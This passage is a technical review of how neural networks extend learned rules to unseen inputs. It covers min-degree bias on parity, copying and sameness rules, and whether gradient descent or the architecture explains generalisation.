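- A Transformer almost recovered the product of four variables with one of them frozen when there were no other inputs. After the researchers added a few irrelevant inputs, it learned the product of the remaining three.
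- In some Transformers each position can use only earlier positions, as in most language models. When Abbe and colleagues also removed the explicit information about position, the leakage depended on where the relevant inputs stood. They tried eight placements of a two-variable parity with one variable frozen. In two of these the leakage was about one half, which makes the output on the unseen inputs close to zero. In the other six it was at most 0.15.

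### Parity from strings with at most one 1

Write each input as a string of 0s and 1s, with 1 in place of −1 and 0 in place of 1, and let w be the number of 1s. The parity of the whole string is (−1)^w. Suppose the training data consist of the all-zero string and the d strings with a single 1, which are the standard basis inputs from before. A function of degree 1 or less is a constant plus a weight for each position that holds a 1. The all-zero string has parity 1, so the constant is 1, and each string with a single 1 has parity −1, so every weight is −2. The only function of degree 1 or less that fits the training data is therefore 1 − 2w.

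For d = 2 this is the function x0 + x1 − 1 from above. It gives −3 for two 1s and −19 for ten, but the parity is 1 in both cases. Its sign is correct for every odd w and wrong for every even w above zero. A classifier that uses the sign would be right on about half of all long strings, despite a perfect score on its training domain.

Abbe and colleagues generalise this in Theorem 22. If the training data contain all strings with at most r 1s, exactly one function of degree r or less fits them. For parity it is

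1 − 2·C(w, 1) + 4·C(w, 2) − ... + (−2)^r·C(w, r),

where C(w, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of w. The full series, with all terms up to i = w, equals (1 − 2)^w, which is the parity. For w up to r nothing is missing from it. For larger w the series stops too early, and the error can be enormous.

| Number of 1s (w) | Parity (−1)^w | Trained on w ≤ 1 | Trained on w ≤ 2 | Trained on w ≤ 3 |
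|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 1 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | −1 | −5 | 7 | −1 |
| 4 | 1 | −7 | 17 | −15 |
| 5 | −1 | −9 | 31 | −49 |
| 10 | 1 | −19 | 161 | −799 |

The theorem also states that the min-degree interpolator's mean squared error over all strings is larger than C(k − 1, r)², where k is the number of variables in the parity. For k = 15, this bound is 196 when r = 1, about 11.8 million when r = 7, and 1 when r = 14. Extending the training data further out can therefore make a min-degree learner worse on the remaining strings, until the data cover most of the range.

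Abbe and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why networks struggle with *length generalization*, which means solving longer problems than those in training. They treat the number of 1s in a string as the length of the problem, because extra 0s do not change its parity. They trained the fully connected network on 15-bit parity, using strings in which the number of 1s was at most 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10, and then using all strings. The fewer 1s the training strings could contain, the smaller the coefficient of the full 15-variable product and the larger those of the short products. The explanation covers parity, where a low-degree substitute always exists, and assumes that the network has the min-degree bias.

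The same bias can speed up learning when no part of the truth table is withheld. Abbe and colleagues first trained a network on strings with few 1s, then raised the maximum number of 1s in stages, so that each stage could build on the products learned in the previous one. The network learned 30-bit parity this way, while the same network failed with ordinary training, even with 100,000 examples.

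### Inputs with more than two values

The min-degree rule is much less reliable when inputs can take more than two values. Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe (2024), in *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen*, trained a Transformer on the product x1·x2 with 15 inputs that could each be −1, 0 or 1. In every training example at least one of x1 and x2 was 1, so x1 + x2 − 1 was again the min-degree interpolator. The Transformer instead settled within about 0.02, in each coefficient, of

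(x1 + x2 − x1² + x1·x2 − x2² + x1²·x2²)/2,

which has degree 4. This polynomial looks arbitrary, but on all nine combinations of −1, 0 and 1 it equals the smaller of the two numbers. If one of the numbers is 1, the smaller number and the product are the same, so the training data could not separate them.

| Unseen input (x1, x2) | Product | x1 + x2 − 1 | Polynomial near the Transformer's solution |
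|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (0, −1) or (−1, 0) | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −3 | −1 |

With a learning rate ten times lower, the coefficients had still not settled after six million steps, though they were trending away from the min-degree interpolator. On another task, where the target was always 1 and x1 was frozen at 1, a Transformer did learn the constant function.

Random features models can fail even on that second task. Pushkin and colleagues prove that with the activation function (1 + z)², and at least three possible values for every other input, the learned function approaches 0.6 + 0.4·x1 instead of 1. They also give two ways to restore the preference for minimal degree. One is to shrink the random weights towards zero while the number of inputs stays fixed, using a polynomial activation function that has no zero coefficients. The other is to encode the inputs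 as equally spaced points on a circle in the complex plane instead of as ordinary integers. The values 1 and −1 are the simplest set of such points, which helps explain why the preference holds in the yes/no case. With three-valued data, the choice of codes for the values could therefore change which extension a model learns.

### Sensitivity and degree in Transformers

Two theoretical papers from 2026 investigate why Transformers have such preferences. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) use *sensitivity*, the number of single-bit changes to an input that would change the output. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity, since changing any bit of any string changes the answer. By contrast, changing one bit of a string with at least two 1s never changes the sign of 1 − 2w.

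They prove that, with probability 1, a Transformer with random weights has at least N^((D − 1)/(2L) − 5) strings of sensitivity zero at every sufficiently large input length N, where L is the number of layers and D is their width. Almost no setting of the weights can therefore compute a function with fewer such strings, such as parity, once the inputs are long enough. A majority vote has exponentially many strings of sensitivity zero, so the theorem does not rule it out, and the Transformers in their experiments learned it reliably.

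The guarantee holds only for long enough strings. For 4 layers of width 256, the formula gives about N^27 strings, which is more than the total number of strings until N reaches about 200. The guarantee therefore cannot apply to typical experiments with 15 inputs. The theorem also rules out the function that copies the first bit, but Kövér and colleagues found that Transformers learn this function without trouble at moderate lengths.

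In *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) derive an upper bound on a Transformer's error that increases with the target's degree and number of products. They assume that training finds weights no larger and no more sensitive to small disturbances than those of a Transformer they construct by hand. Their trained networks met this condition on targets of degree 5 or less.

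For the parity of a string of length T, the bound grows exponentially with T if the Transformer must answer in one step. If it writes out the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on, each step combines only two bits, and the bound grows in proportion to T. However, a large upper bound does not prove that the error is large. Lintilhac and Shaikh also consider new examples from the training distribution, so their result gives no guarantee for withheld rows.

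*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports that a Transformer recovered an XOR pattern withheld from its training data on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that update according to their neighbours. The paper presents this result as evidence that the architecture is not limited to matching patterns, though it does not dispute that Transformers often rely on pattern matching or that they fail on longer inputs.

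### A mask built from the rule

In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) deliberately changed the bias by giving a Transformer an attention mask, a table with one adjustable number for each pair of input positions. A large positive number leaves the attention between two positions almost unchanged, and a large negative number nearly removes it. At the start of training, the numbers were 20 for pairs that the rule needs and −20 for all others, which reduced attention within the other pairs by a factor of about 500 million.

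They tested the mask on tasks from Abbe and colleagues, with five seeds (numbers that fix the random choices in a training run). The table gives the average accuracy as a percentage.

| Task | Default, seen | Default, unseen | With mask, seen | With mask, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of two inputs | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Majority of three | 100 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Circle of three-variable products | 94 | 4 | 99 | 99 |

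The default scores are close to what the min-degree interpolator would give. That interpolator has the wrong sign on every unseen input in the parity task and the right sign on half of the unseen inputs in the majority task. On the target with coefficients 1, −1.25 and 1.5, the mask reduced the error on unseen inputs from 15.0 to 5.4.

When Ma and colleagues built the same attention pattern into the ordinary starting weights, it had no such effect on parity. Training soon overwrote the pattern, and accuracy on the unseen inputs stayed at 0 per cent. Masks with random or all-zero starting values also scored 0 per cent. The correct mask failed too when its starting values were 1 and −1, or 5 and −5. With starting values of 10 and −10, its accuracy on the unseen inputs averaged 59 per cent and varied widely between seeds.

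Ma and colleagues had to know the rule to design these masks. For parity, they opened the connections between the two inputs that matter and closed the rest. For the majority vote, they also used what they knew about the wrong answer. The min-degree interpolator contains products of two votes, so they blocked attention between different positions to discourage it. They call this an oracle assumption and note that such knowledge may not be available for other tasks, such as language tasks. They could not have chosen the parity mask by its accuracy on the seen inputs, because every mask they tried reached 100 per cent.

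## Recognising and copying: rules of sameness

The parity of two yes/no inputs is the smallest rule of sameness, since it depends only on whether they agree. People readily extend such rules to new symbols. Someone who learns that AA and GG are good words and AG is a bad one will accept YY and reject YZ. Since the 1990s, psychologists and linguists have argued over whether neural networks can do this. Most of the networks in that debate are tiny by current standards, but they are simple enough that researchers can see why a network extends a rule one way rather than another.

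### A last digit that is always 0

Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, trained networks with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs to copy ten-digit binary numbers. Networks trained on all 1,024 numbers copied them correctly. Networks trained only on the even numbers, which end in 0, failed on the odd ones. For example, a network given ten 1s returned nine 1s followed by a 0. Changing the learning rate, the order of the examples, or the number of hidden units or layers did not help.

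Two rules fit all the even numbers. One copies every digit, and the other copies the first nine and then writes 0. They agree on all 512 even numbers and disagree on all 512 odd ones, so both would get a perfect score on any in-distribution test. Marcus calls the network's answer a reasonable induction, because the last output was never 1 in training. But in informal tests of a five-digit version, adults consistently copied the final 1.

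The network's answer follows from how training updates the weights. A weight changes only when its input is nonzero. The last input is always 0 during training, so its weights keep their random starting values. The weights into each output unit also change only in response to that unit's own error, so when nine output units learn to copy, this has no effect on the weights into the tenth, whose correct answer is always 0.

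Mitchell and Bowers (2021) point out in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap* that people have information that a fully connected network lacks. People recognise the same two symbols in every position, and they see that each input position corresponds to an output position. If each position had its own pair of arbitrary symbols and the output order was shuffled, so that !h\*7@ became 8j?:y, people would find it much harder to guess the output for an unseen symbol. A fully connected network faces this harder problem even with ordinary digits, because nothing in its design links a 1 in one position to a 1 in another.

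The way the numbers are written also affects the answer. Suppose a single-layer linear network starts from zero weights and trains on all the even numbers. If the digits are written as 0 and 1, its last output is 0 for every input. If −1 replaces 0, the last input is −1 throughout training. As with the frozen inputs in the previous section, training then changes the constant term and the last input's weight by equal amounts. The last output becomes (x − 1)/2, where x is the last input. This gives −1 for even numbers and 0 for odd ones, which is halfway between the two possible digits. The whole number can also be entered as a single quantity. Marcus (2003) notes in *Relations between Variables* that a network with one input and one output then copies every number if its only weight is 1, and that a few even numbers are enough to teach it that weight.

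### What counts as outside the training space

Marcus defines the *training space* by feature values, such as "the last digit is 1". An input is inside the space if all its feature values occurred in training, even if their combination is new, and outside it otherwise. He claims that standard networks cannot extend rules like copying outside this space.

Elman, in *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, replied by distinguishing two very different meanings of "outside the training space". One is using a familiar word in an unfamiliar role, which Elman considered important and possible for networks. The other, which Marcus had in mind, is responding to a kind of signal the network has never received. Elman found failures of this second kind unsurprising and compared them to an experiment in which cats raised without seeing horizontal stripes did not develop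 neurons sensitive to them. On this view, infants and adults appear to do better only because they have met the relevant features outside the experiment.

To test the use of familiar words in new roles, Elman trained a network to predict the next word in 1,000 artificial sentences. The word "boy" appeared as a subject but never as an object. After 5,000 training steps, the network gave "boy" little chance of following "the girl talks to". After 10,000 steps, it predicted "boy" there, because "boy" had appeared in many of the same contexts as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", and the network had come to represent them similarly. With much more training on the same sentences, the prediction faded, so whether the network extended "boy" to the object role depended on when training stopped.

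Elman's point about outside experience is fair, but Marcus had tried giving a network such experience. The network first learned to copy both odd and even binary numbers, and then trained on reversing the digits of even numbers only. It still failed to reverse odd numbers, so its experience of copying numbers that end in 1 did not carry over to reversing them.

Mitchell and Bowers found that changing a network's architecture was enough to make it copy numbers outside its training set. They trained two single-layer networks to copy the 16 even five-digit binary numbers and tested them on the 16 odd ones. One network was fully connected. The other was *convolutional*, meaning it applied the same small set of weights at every position, so whatever it learned about copying the first four digits also applied to the fifth. Over 100 random starts, both networks copied every even number. The fully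 connected network copied 12 per cent of the odd numbers, probably because of lucky starting weights on the last input, while the convolutional network copied all of them. The fully connected network can compute every function that the convolutional one can, so the improvement came from ruling out other functions.

Mitchell and Bowers used the same idea on a task from a 1999 experiment with seven-month-old infants. Marcus and three other researchers had played the infants two minutes of three-word sequences with one pattern, such as "ga ti ga" (ABA). The infants then attended longer to new words in a different pattern, such as "wo fe fe" (ABB). Mitchell and Bowers trained networks to tell the two patterns apart and tested them on words absent from training. A fully connected network scored 45 per cent, about the level of guessing. A network that applied the same weights to every word scored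 100 per cent, but building it required knowing in advance that swapping one word for another should not matter.

### A proof that YY and YZ score the same

Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, formalised the argument about unseen symbols as a theorem. A learner is trained on two-letter words, each labelled 1 if its letters match and 0 if they differ. No training word contains Y or Z. The theorem gives conditions under which the learner cannot distinguish YY from YZ.

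Let L(D, w) be the score that the learner gives to word w after training on data D. Let τ be the transformation that swaps Y and Z in the second position of a word and changes nothing else, so that τ(YY) = YZ. The proof needs two conditions:

1. The transformation leaves the training data unchanged: τ(D) = D. This is true because no training word contains Y or Z.
2. The learner treats transformed data alike: L(τ(D), τ(w)) = L(D, w). If someone applies τ to both the training words and the test word, the score stays the same.

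It follows that

L(D, YZ) = L(τ(D), τ(YY)) = L(D, YY).

The first step uses condition 1 and the second uses condition 2. The learner must therefore be wrong about at least one of the two words.

Whether condition 2 holds depends on how the letters are turned into numbers. In a *one-hot encoding*, each of the 26 letters is its own standard basis vector, and a word is two such vectors joined into a list of 52 numbers. YY has 1s in places 25 and 51, and YZ has them in places 25 and 52. The transformation τ only swaps the numbers in places 51 and 52. Swapping the first-layer weights for those two places as well cancels its effect on the network's output.

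If the starting weights are all drawn at random in the same way, a start with those weights exchanged is just as likely as the original. Under gradient descent, the two training runs then differ only by that exchange. Since the scores depend on the random start, the theorem guarantees that YY and YZ have the same distribution of scores. A particular network may score YY higher by chance, but it was equally likely to score YZ higher.

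The argument holds for any number of layers, because the exchange affects only the first layer. It also holds with more words made from the letters A to X, because condition 1 still holds.

### Codes that overlap

In a *distributed encoding*, letters share parts of their codes. Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2021), in *Invariance, encodings, and generalization*, compared one-hot encoding with a code in which three of each letter's 26 numbers, chosen at random, are 1. On average, each number is 1 for nearly three of the 24 training letters, so training changes most of the weights that Y uses. Swapping the codes of Y and Z is no longer a simple relabelling of inputs, and the proof of condition 2 fails. The paper also tests random codes at right angles to one another, for which the proof still works with ordinary gradient descent.

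Each network trained on the 24 matching words from AA to XX and 48 random mismatched words. The researchers repeated this 40 times for networks with one, two and three hidden layers of 256 units. With one-hot codes and right-angled codes, the scores for new words did not separate matching from mismatched pairs. With the distributed code, YY and ZZ scored higher on average than YZ and ZY, but the scores were far from the correct values of 1 for YY and ZZ and 0 for YZ and ZY. The 2020 experiments had produced the same pattern with Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent.

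Even a distributed code does not remove the problem completely. The codes of 24 training letters span at most 24 of the 26 dimensions, so there are two directions, α and β, at right angles to all of them and to each other. Brugiapaglia and colleagues prove that a network trained in the same way gives the same distribution of scores to the "words" αα and αβ. But α and β probably do not encode any letter, so they may not be fair test items.

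In another experiment, one network classified images of handwritten digits, and a second used the classifier's outputs to judge whether two images showed the same digit. The second network was trained only on the digits 0 to 7. On pairs of 8s and 9s, it did better when the classifier had made one pass through its training data than when it had made twelve, even though the classifier itself scored higher on its own test after twelve. A well-trained classifier produces outputs close to one-hot codes, while a poorly trained one produces overlapping codes.

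Networks can fail to generalise a rule of sameness even when the individual features are familiar. Kopparti and Weyde (2019), in *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks*, trained networks to judge whether two strings of bits were equal. Both values of every bit can occur in training, so most test pairs are inside Marcus's training space. Networks with one hidden layer reached 100 per cent accuracy on the training pairs but only 48 to 55 per cent on new pairs, where guessing gives 50. For ten-bit strings, accuracy did not exceed 68 per cent even when 95 per cent of the data was used for training. Accuracy rose to 100 per cent when units that computed the absolute difference between corresponding bits were added alongside the hidden layer. With these units, the network only has to learn that any difference means "not equal".

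### Shared input weights and Transformers

The 2021 paper's extension of the theorem to recurrent networks, which read one letter at a time through the same input weights, does not hold as stated. Because the weights are shared, the two Ys in YY always produce the same internal vector, while Y and Z produce different ones, even if the weights for Y and Z still have their random starting values. A network that scores words by the distance between the two vectors could therefore accept YY and reject YZ. The proof replaces Y with Z in the second position only, which requires separate weights for each position. Symmetry still implies that YY scores like ZZ, and YZ like ZY.

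In the experiments, recurrent networks with one-hot codes failed even though their architecture allows the correct answer. Their failure must therefore come from the weights that training produced. Small starting weights may have contributed, because they make the vectors for unseen letters hard to tell apart.

Brugiapaglia and colleagues left open whether Transformers can learn the rule. A Transformer normally looks up each symbol's vector in one table for all positions, so the swap argument does not rule out learning it. Today's language models also rarely receive a completely new symbol, since they split an unfamiliar word such as "blicket" into familiar fragments, and they routinely copy such words from a prompt. The old claim that neural networks cannot copy new items is therefore wrong as a general statement. But a Transformer can learn the wrong rule of sameness for two bits, as Abbe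 and colleagues' Transformers did when the row with two −1s was missing from the training data.

### One image to copy

In *Identity Crisis*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2019) trained networks to copy a single 28 × 28 pixel image of a handwritten 7, then tested them on other images. Two functions that fit this example are the identity, which returns any image unchanged, and the constant function, which always returns the 7. Every architecture in the study could represent the identity, and all the networks learned to reproduce the training image.

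A fully connected network with one layer learned neither function. Let p be the part of a new image x that is a multiple of the training image. Zhang and colleagues prove that the trained network's output is

p + R·(x − p),

where R is the table of random starting weights. The reason is the same as for the linear model trained on a single example. The network copies p correctly and turns the rest of the image into noise.

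A convolutional layer, by contrast, applies the same weights around every pixel. With a 5 × 5 filter and a greyscale image, it has 25 weights, and one image provides 784 patches to train them. If r is the number of linearly independent patches, m the number of weights and C the number of colour channels, the average squared error on a new image is at most of the order of m(m/C − r)/C, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here m is 25 and C is 1, so when r reaches 25 the bound falls to zero and the layer, trained on a single image, copies every image exactly.

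With more layers, the behaviour changed:

| Network trained on one image | Output on a new image |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, 1 layer | Mostly noise |
| Fully connected, 9 hidden layers | The training image |
| Convolutional, up to 5 layers | A close copy, with flaws at the borders |
| Convolutional, intermediate depth | Outlines of the shapes |
| Convolutional, 20 layers | The training image |

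The changes were gradual. Fully connected networks began to favour the constant function at only three hidden layers. Zhang and colleagues say that convolutional networks with up to 10 layers can generalise from the single image. The shift from outlines towards the constant 7 began at about 15 layers.

The constant function is hard for a convolutional network to produce, because the network applies the same weights everywhere and nothing in them marks a position. The 20-layer network produced it by using the blank padding around the image to build up a 7 inwards from the borders over its last several layers. Five-layer networks gave blurrier copies as their filters grew, and were strongly biased towards the constant function when the filters were large enough to cover the whole image.

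More training data changed the result for some architectures. After training on 60,000 handwritten digits, a 20-layer convolutional network came close to the identity function on other kinds of images, but fully connected networks with one layer and with ten layers did not. All three reproduced new digits well, so testing them only on digits would not have revealed this difference.

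## Does gradient descent choose the function, or does the architecture?

The image-copying networks in the previous section were all trained with gradient descent, but networks with different architectures treated a new image differently. In the linear model with one training example, the architecture stayed the same and the starting weights determined the answer. Researchers disagree about whether the training rule or the architecture matters more in ordinary networks.

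One explanation is that gradient descent favours some functions that fit the training data exactly over others that the network could represent equally well. *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) proposed a rival explanation, the *volume hypothesis*. It holds that among all the weight settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more volume than those that generalise badly. Almost any search would then find a good one, and good generalisation would be due to the architecture, which determines what function each weight setting computes.

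A direct test is to replace gradient descent with *guess-and-check*, which redraws all the weights at random until the network gets every training example right. Among the functions that fit the examples, it selects each one only in proportion to the share of random draws that produce it.

For a linear model the two procedures can agree exactly. The training input is again (1, 2) with output 5, and both starting weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Gradient descent changes only the part of the weights that lies along (1, 2). Guess-and-check keeps only draws with w1 + 2·w2 very close to 5, which doesn't constrain the part at right angles to (1, 2). Both procedures therefore end at (1, 2) + z·(2, −1)/√5, where z is a random number with the same normal distribution. On the new input (1, 0) both give answers that average 1, with a standard deviation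 of about 0.89. This agreement isn't guaranteed in a network with hidden layers, so researchers have had to test for it with experiments.

### Random weights and simple functions

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) studies the map from weight settings to the functions they produce. Many settings produce the same function, and some functions have vastly more settings than others. The paper uses a result from algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by description length, to argue that the functions with the most settings should be simple.

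Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured this bias for functions of seven yes/no inputs. Seven such inputs have 128 possible combinations, which gives 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They drew 100 million random weight settings for a ten-layer network with tanh units and recorded which function each one computed. They scored each function's complexity by listing its 128 outputs in a fixed order and applying a measure based on data compression, which is low when the list repeats patterns. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

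A random network is more likely to compute a given simple function than a given complex one, but the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with each extra bit, the two effects cancel, and the network is about as likely to compute a function of one level of complexity as another. Mingard and colleagues found nearly this balance when the random weights had a small spread. When the spread was eight times larger, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but there were so many complex functions that most random networks computed one of them.

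They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. They used a form of *stochastic gradient descent* (SGD), the usual variant of gradient descent, which computes each update from a small batch of examples. All the networks fitted their 64 training examples perfectly. On simple targets, networks that started from the small spread made far fewer errors on the test inputs than those that started from the large one. On very complex targets, both did badly. A learner that picked uniformly at random from all 2^64 functions that fit the training examples did no better than chance on any target.

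Mingard and colleagues also predicted the trained networks' behaviour without training any. They multiplied the share of random networks at each level of complexity by the chance that a function at that level would fit the training examples. The result matched the main trends in what SGD found, which favours the architecture as the explanation. However, the match was only approximate, and the networks learned functions with only 128 possible inputs.

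### Guessing weights until a network fits

Chiang and colleagues trained image classifiers with several methods that use no gradients. They reported test accuracy comparable to SGD's when there were few training examples, which is when these methods need the least compute. They concluded that good generalisation does not depend strongly on the choice of optimiser.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of this agreement to the starting weights. Using SGD and guess-and-check separately, they collected 2,000 small convolutional networks per method that perfectly fit 16 images of handwritten 0s and 7s. When they drew every starting weight from the range −1 to 1, as in the earlier work, SGD averaged 83.6 per cent accuracy on new images and guess-and-check averaged 82.8. When they used a standard method that scales the starting weights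 to the size of each layer, SGD's average rose to 96.3 per cent, while guess-and-check's stayed about the same.

The starting scale affects SGD but not guess-and-check. Multiplying the weights of a layer in a ReLU network by a positive number multiplies the outputs by the same number and leaves the larger output larger, so random networks make the same classifications at any scale. Under SGD, large weights produce large outputs, so the loss is already close to zero once the network classifies every training image correctly. The updates then become tiny, and training nearly stops while the boundary between the two digits still runs close to some of the images. Peleg and Hein also used SGD to train networks found by guess-and-check. These networks already fitted all the training images, but further training improved their test accuracy in almost every case.

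Peleg and Hein next varied width and depth separately, using three architectures and pairs of classes from two image collections. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, but almost no better when found by guess-and-check. The chance that a random network fitted the data did not change with width. They therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD. Adding layers consistently worsened generalisation under guess-and-check, and either worsened it or left it unchanged under SGD, so they attribute the harm from depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since they used at most 32 training images.

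That limit exists because guessing takes too many tries. Random guesses correctly label 32 images from two classes about once in 4 billion tries. With 600 images and ten classes, they would succeed once in 10^600 tries. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, reached this size with a method from statistical physics. They restricted every weight to 1 or −1 and ran a random walk that flipped a few weights at a time. They kept a running estimate of how many weight settings had each combination of training and test accuracy, and steered the walk away from combinations with high estimates. Once the walk visited all combinations about equally often, the estimates showed which test accuracy was most common among networks that fit the training data perfectly.

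The table gives their results for the smallest of three networks, which had about 76,000 weights. The last column, calculated from their accuracies, is the error rate of the typical random fit divided by that of gradient descent.

| Data and number of training images | Typical random fit (%) | Gradient descent (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 30.2 | 1.7 |
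| Handwritten digits, 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| Handwritten digits, 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Clothing, 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Clothing, 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Clothing, 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 9.1 | 1.4 |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient descent generally shrinks as the training set grows. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's result with a 2026 experiment by Yang and three colleagues, who used larger training sets and found that typical fitting networks often did as well as carefully tuned SGD. The gap in percentage points did shrink, except for a deeper network on handwritten digits, where it fell from 25.7 to 8.3 points and then rose to 12.6. But when measured by the ratio of errors, gradient descent's advantage grew with more data on digits and shrank only on clothing. The results also cover only networks with two-valued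 weights, so they are weak evidence about training on many thousands of images.

Solutions that occupy more volume also do not always generalise better. If a network is trained on a large dataset, the weights it learns can also fit a small subset of that data. These weights generalise better than those learned from the subset alone, but training on the subset does not find them. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (Fan, Sandlund and Ko, 2025) suggests that this is because they occupy less volume than the worse solutions, which makes training less likely to reach them.

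### A theorem about random interpolators

*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi, 2025) proves that, with enough data, a network whose weights are drawn at random from all the settings that fit the data is exactly right. The theorem assumes that a fixed "teacher" function produces the training outputs without noise, and that the network can represent this function exactly. Let D be the number of adjustable weights, and T the dimension of the set of weight settings that reproduce the teacher on every input. Given at least D − T + 1 examples, the random draw is correct with probability 1.

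The proof works by counting dimensions. Each example adds an equation that the weights must satisfy, which removes a dimension from the set of wrong weight settings that still fit the examples. After D − T + 1 examples, this set has fewer dimensions than the set of correct settings, so a random draw has no chance of landing in it, just as a random point in a square has no chance of falling on a given line.

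Extra weights do little harm under this theorem because they add correct settings as well as wrong ones. A fully connected network with 10 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and one output has 12,001 weights, including constant terms. If the teacher has the same form but only 5 hidden units, Yoshida and colleagues' bound is 1,057 examples.

The theorem also assumes that the network and the teacher are *analytic*, which means that near every point they equal a power series. Networks with tanh units are analytic. If two analytic functions on a connected input space agree on any region, however small, they agree everywhere. The random interpolator therefore matches the teacher even in parts of the input space with no training examples, which is a much stronger result than a good test score.

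But the training inputs must come from a region of full dimension. In most of the cases so far they don't, because an input that is always 1, a last digit that is always 0, and the standard basis inputs each confine the data to a lower-dimensional set. ReLU networks are also not analytic, so two of them can agree on a whole region and differ elsewhere. For example, x1 and |x1| agree when x1 is positive and differ when it is negative. Real networks also fit their examples only approximately, and functions that nearly agree on the training region can diverge far from it.

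### When the training rule changes the answer

The clearest proofs that the training rule matters are for linear classifiers. Suppose the only training example is the input (1, 2) with the label "yes", and the model outputs "yes" whenever w1·x1 + w2·x2 is positive. The usual classification loss keeps falling as the weights grow, so the weights never converge. Vardi explains that under gradient descent their direction still converges to the one with the largest *margin*, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. Here that direction is (1, 2).

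If we write each weight as the product of two adjustable numbers, the model can still represent the same functions. But if training continues indefinitely, it now tends towards weights with a small sum of absolute values, and their direction converges to (0, 1). On the new input (3, −1), the direction (1, 2) gives a score of 1, or "yes", while (0, 1) gives −1, or "no".

As with squared loss, the starting scale matters. According to Vardi, some models of this kind behave like the ordinary linear classifier if they start from large values and training stops at a fixed small loss. Results about endless training therefore may not apply to real runs. Even for the ordinary linear classifier, the distance from the final direction shrinks only in proportion to 1/log T after T steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps.

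Similar effects appear in nonlinear networks. Abbe and colleagues found one for the learning rate in experiments, and Boursier and colleagues proved one for the starting weights. Pakman and colleagues trained the same small network with updates computed from all 600 digit images and with updates from batches of 60. It averaged 88.5 per cent with full updates and 81.7 per cent with batches, a difference about as large as the one between batch training and the typical random fit.

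The scale of the starting weights can be counted as part of the optimiser's bias or the architecture's. In a ReLU network, it changes the result of training but not how random networks classify inputs, so Peleg and Hein treat it as part of the optimiser's bias. Mingard and colleagues use tanh networks, where the scale changes which functions random weights produce, so they treat it as part of the bias that exists before training. An engineer who asks whether "the architecture" explains a result therefore has to specify the starting weights as well.

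Nearly all these experiments use in-distribution tests, so they do not show whether networks trained on 0s and 7s by guess-and-check would classify a 3 the same way as networks trained by SGD. To learn about behaviour outside the training domain, researchers would need to compare the two procedures on inputs from a region of input space withheld from training.

The linear calculation above applies to every model that is linear in its trained weights, including the random features model of Abbe and colleagues. If the output weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and equal variances, the average of all draws that fit the training data is the minimum-norm solution. In large models that solution is close to the min-degree interpolator, so on the missing row of a parity table, guess-and-check would on average give the same wrong answer as gradient descent from zero. In that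 case the preference for low degree comes from the architecture, and changing the search method would not remove it.

### Whether to trust a preference for simple functions

A bias towards simple functions helps only when the true function is simple in the same sense. The strongly biased networks of Mingard and colleagues usually learned a function simpler than the target, even when the target was fairly simple. A function that is too simple can be wrong because it leaves out a condition that matters only in rare cases.

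Which functions count as simple also depends on how one describes them. In the parity example, the rival 1 − 2w has the lower degree, but a short program can compute parity by counting the 1s, so preferring low degree and preferring short programs can lead to different extensions. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a short program can also round a number down to the nearest ten, a function that low-degree polynomials fit badly. They add that any preference can count as a preference for simplicity. It only takes a language that gives the favoured functions short names, as a language with a word for "grue" does.

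Ebtekar and colleagues nevertheless defend a universal bias, starting from *Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It treats every possible program as a predictor and gives a program of n bits the starting weight 2^(−n). Its prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions, and a program loses weight whenever it assigns a low probability to what happens.

To see why this works for any computable pattern, suppose an n-bit program assigns probability P to the observed data. The average gives this program weight 2^(−n), so it assigns the data a probability of at least 2^(−n)·P. If loss is the base-2 logarithm of 1/probability, the average's total loss is at most n bits more than the program's, however long the sequence is.

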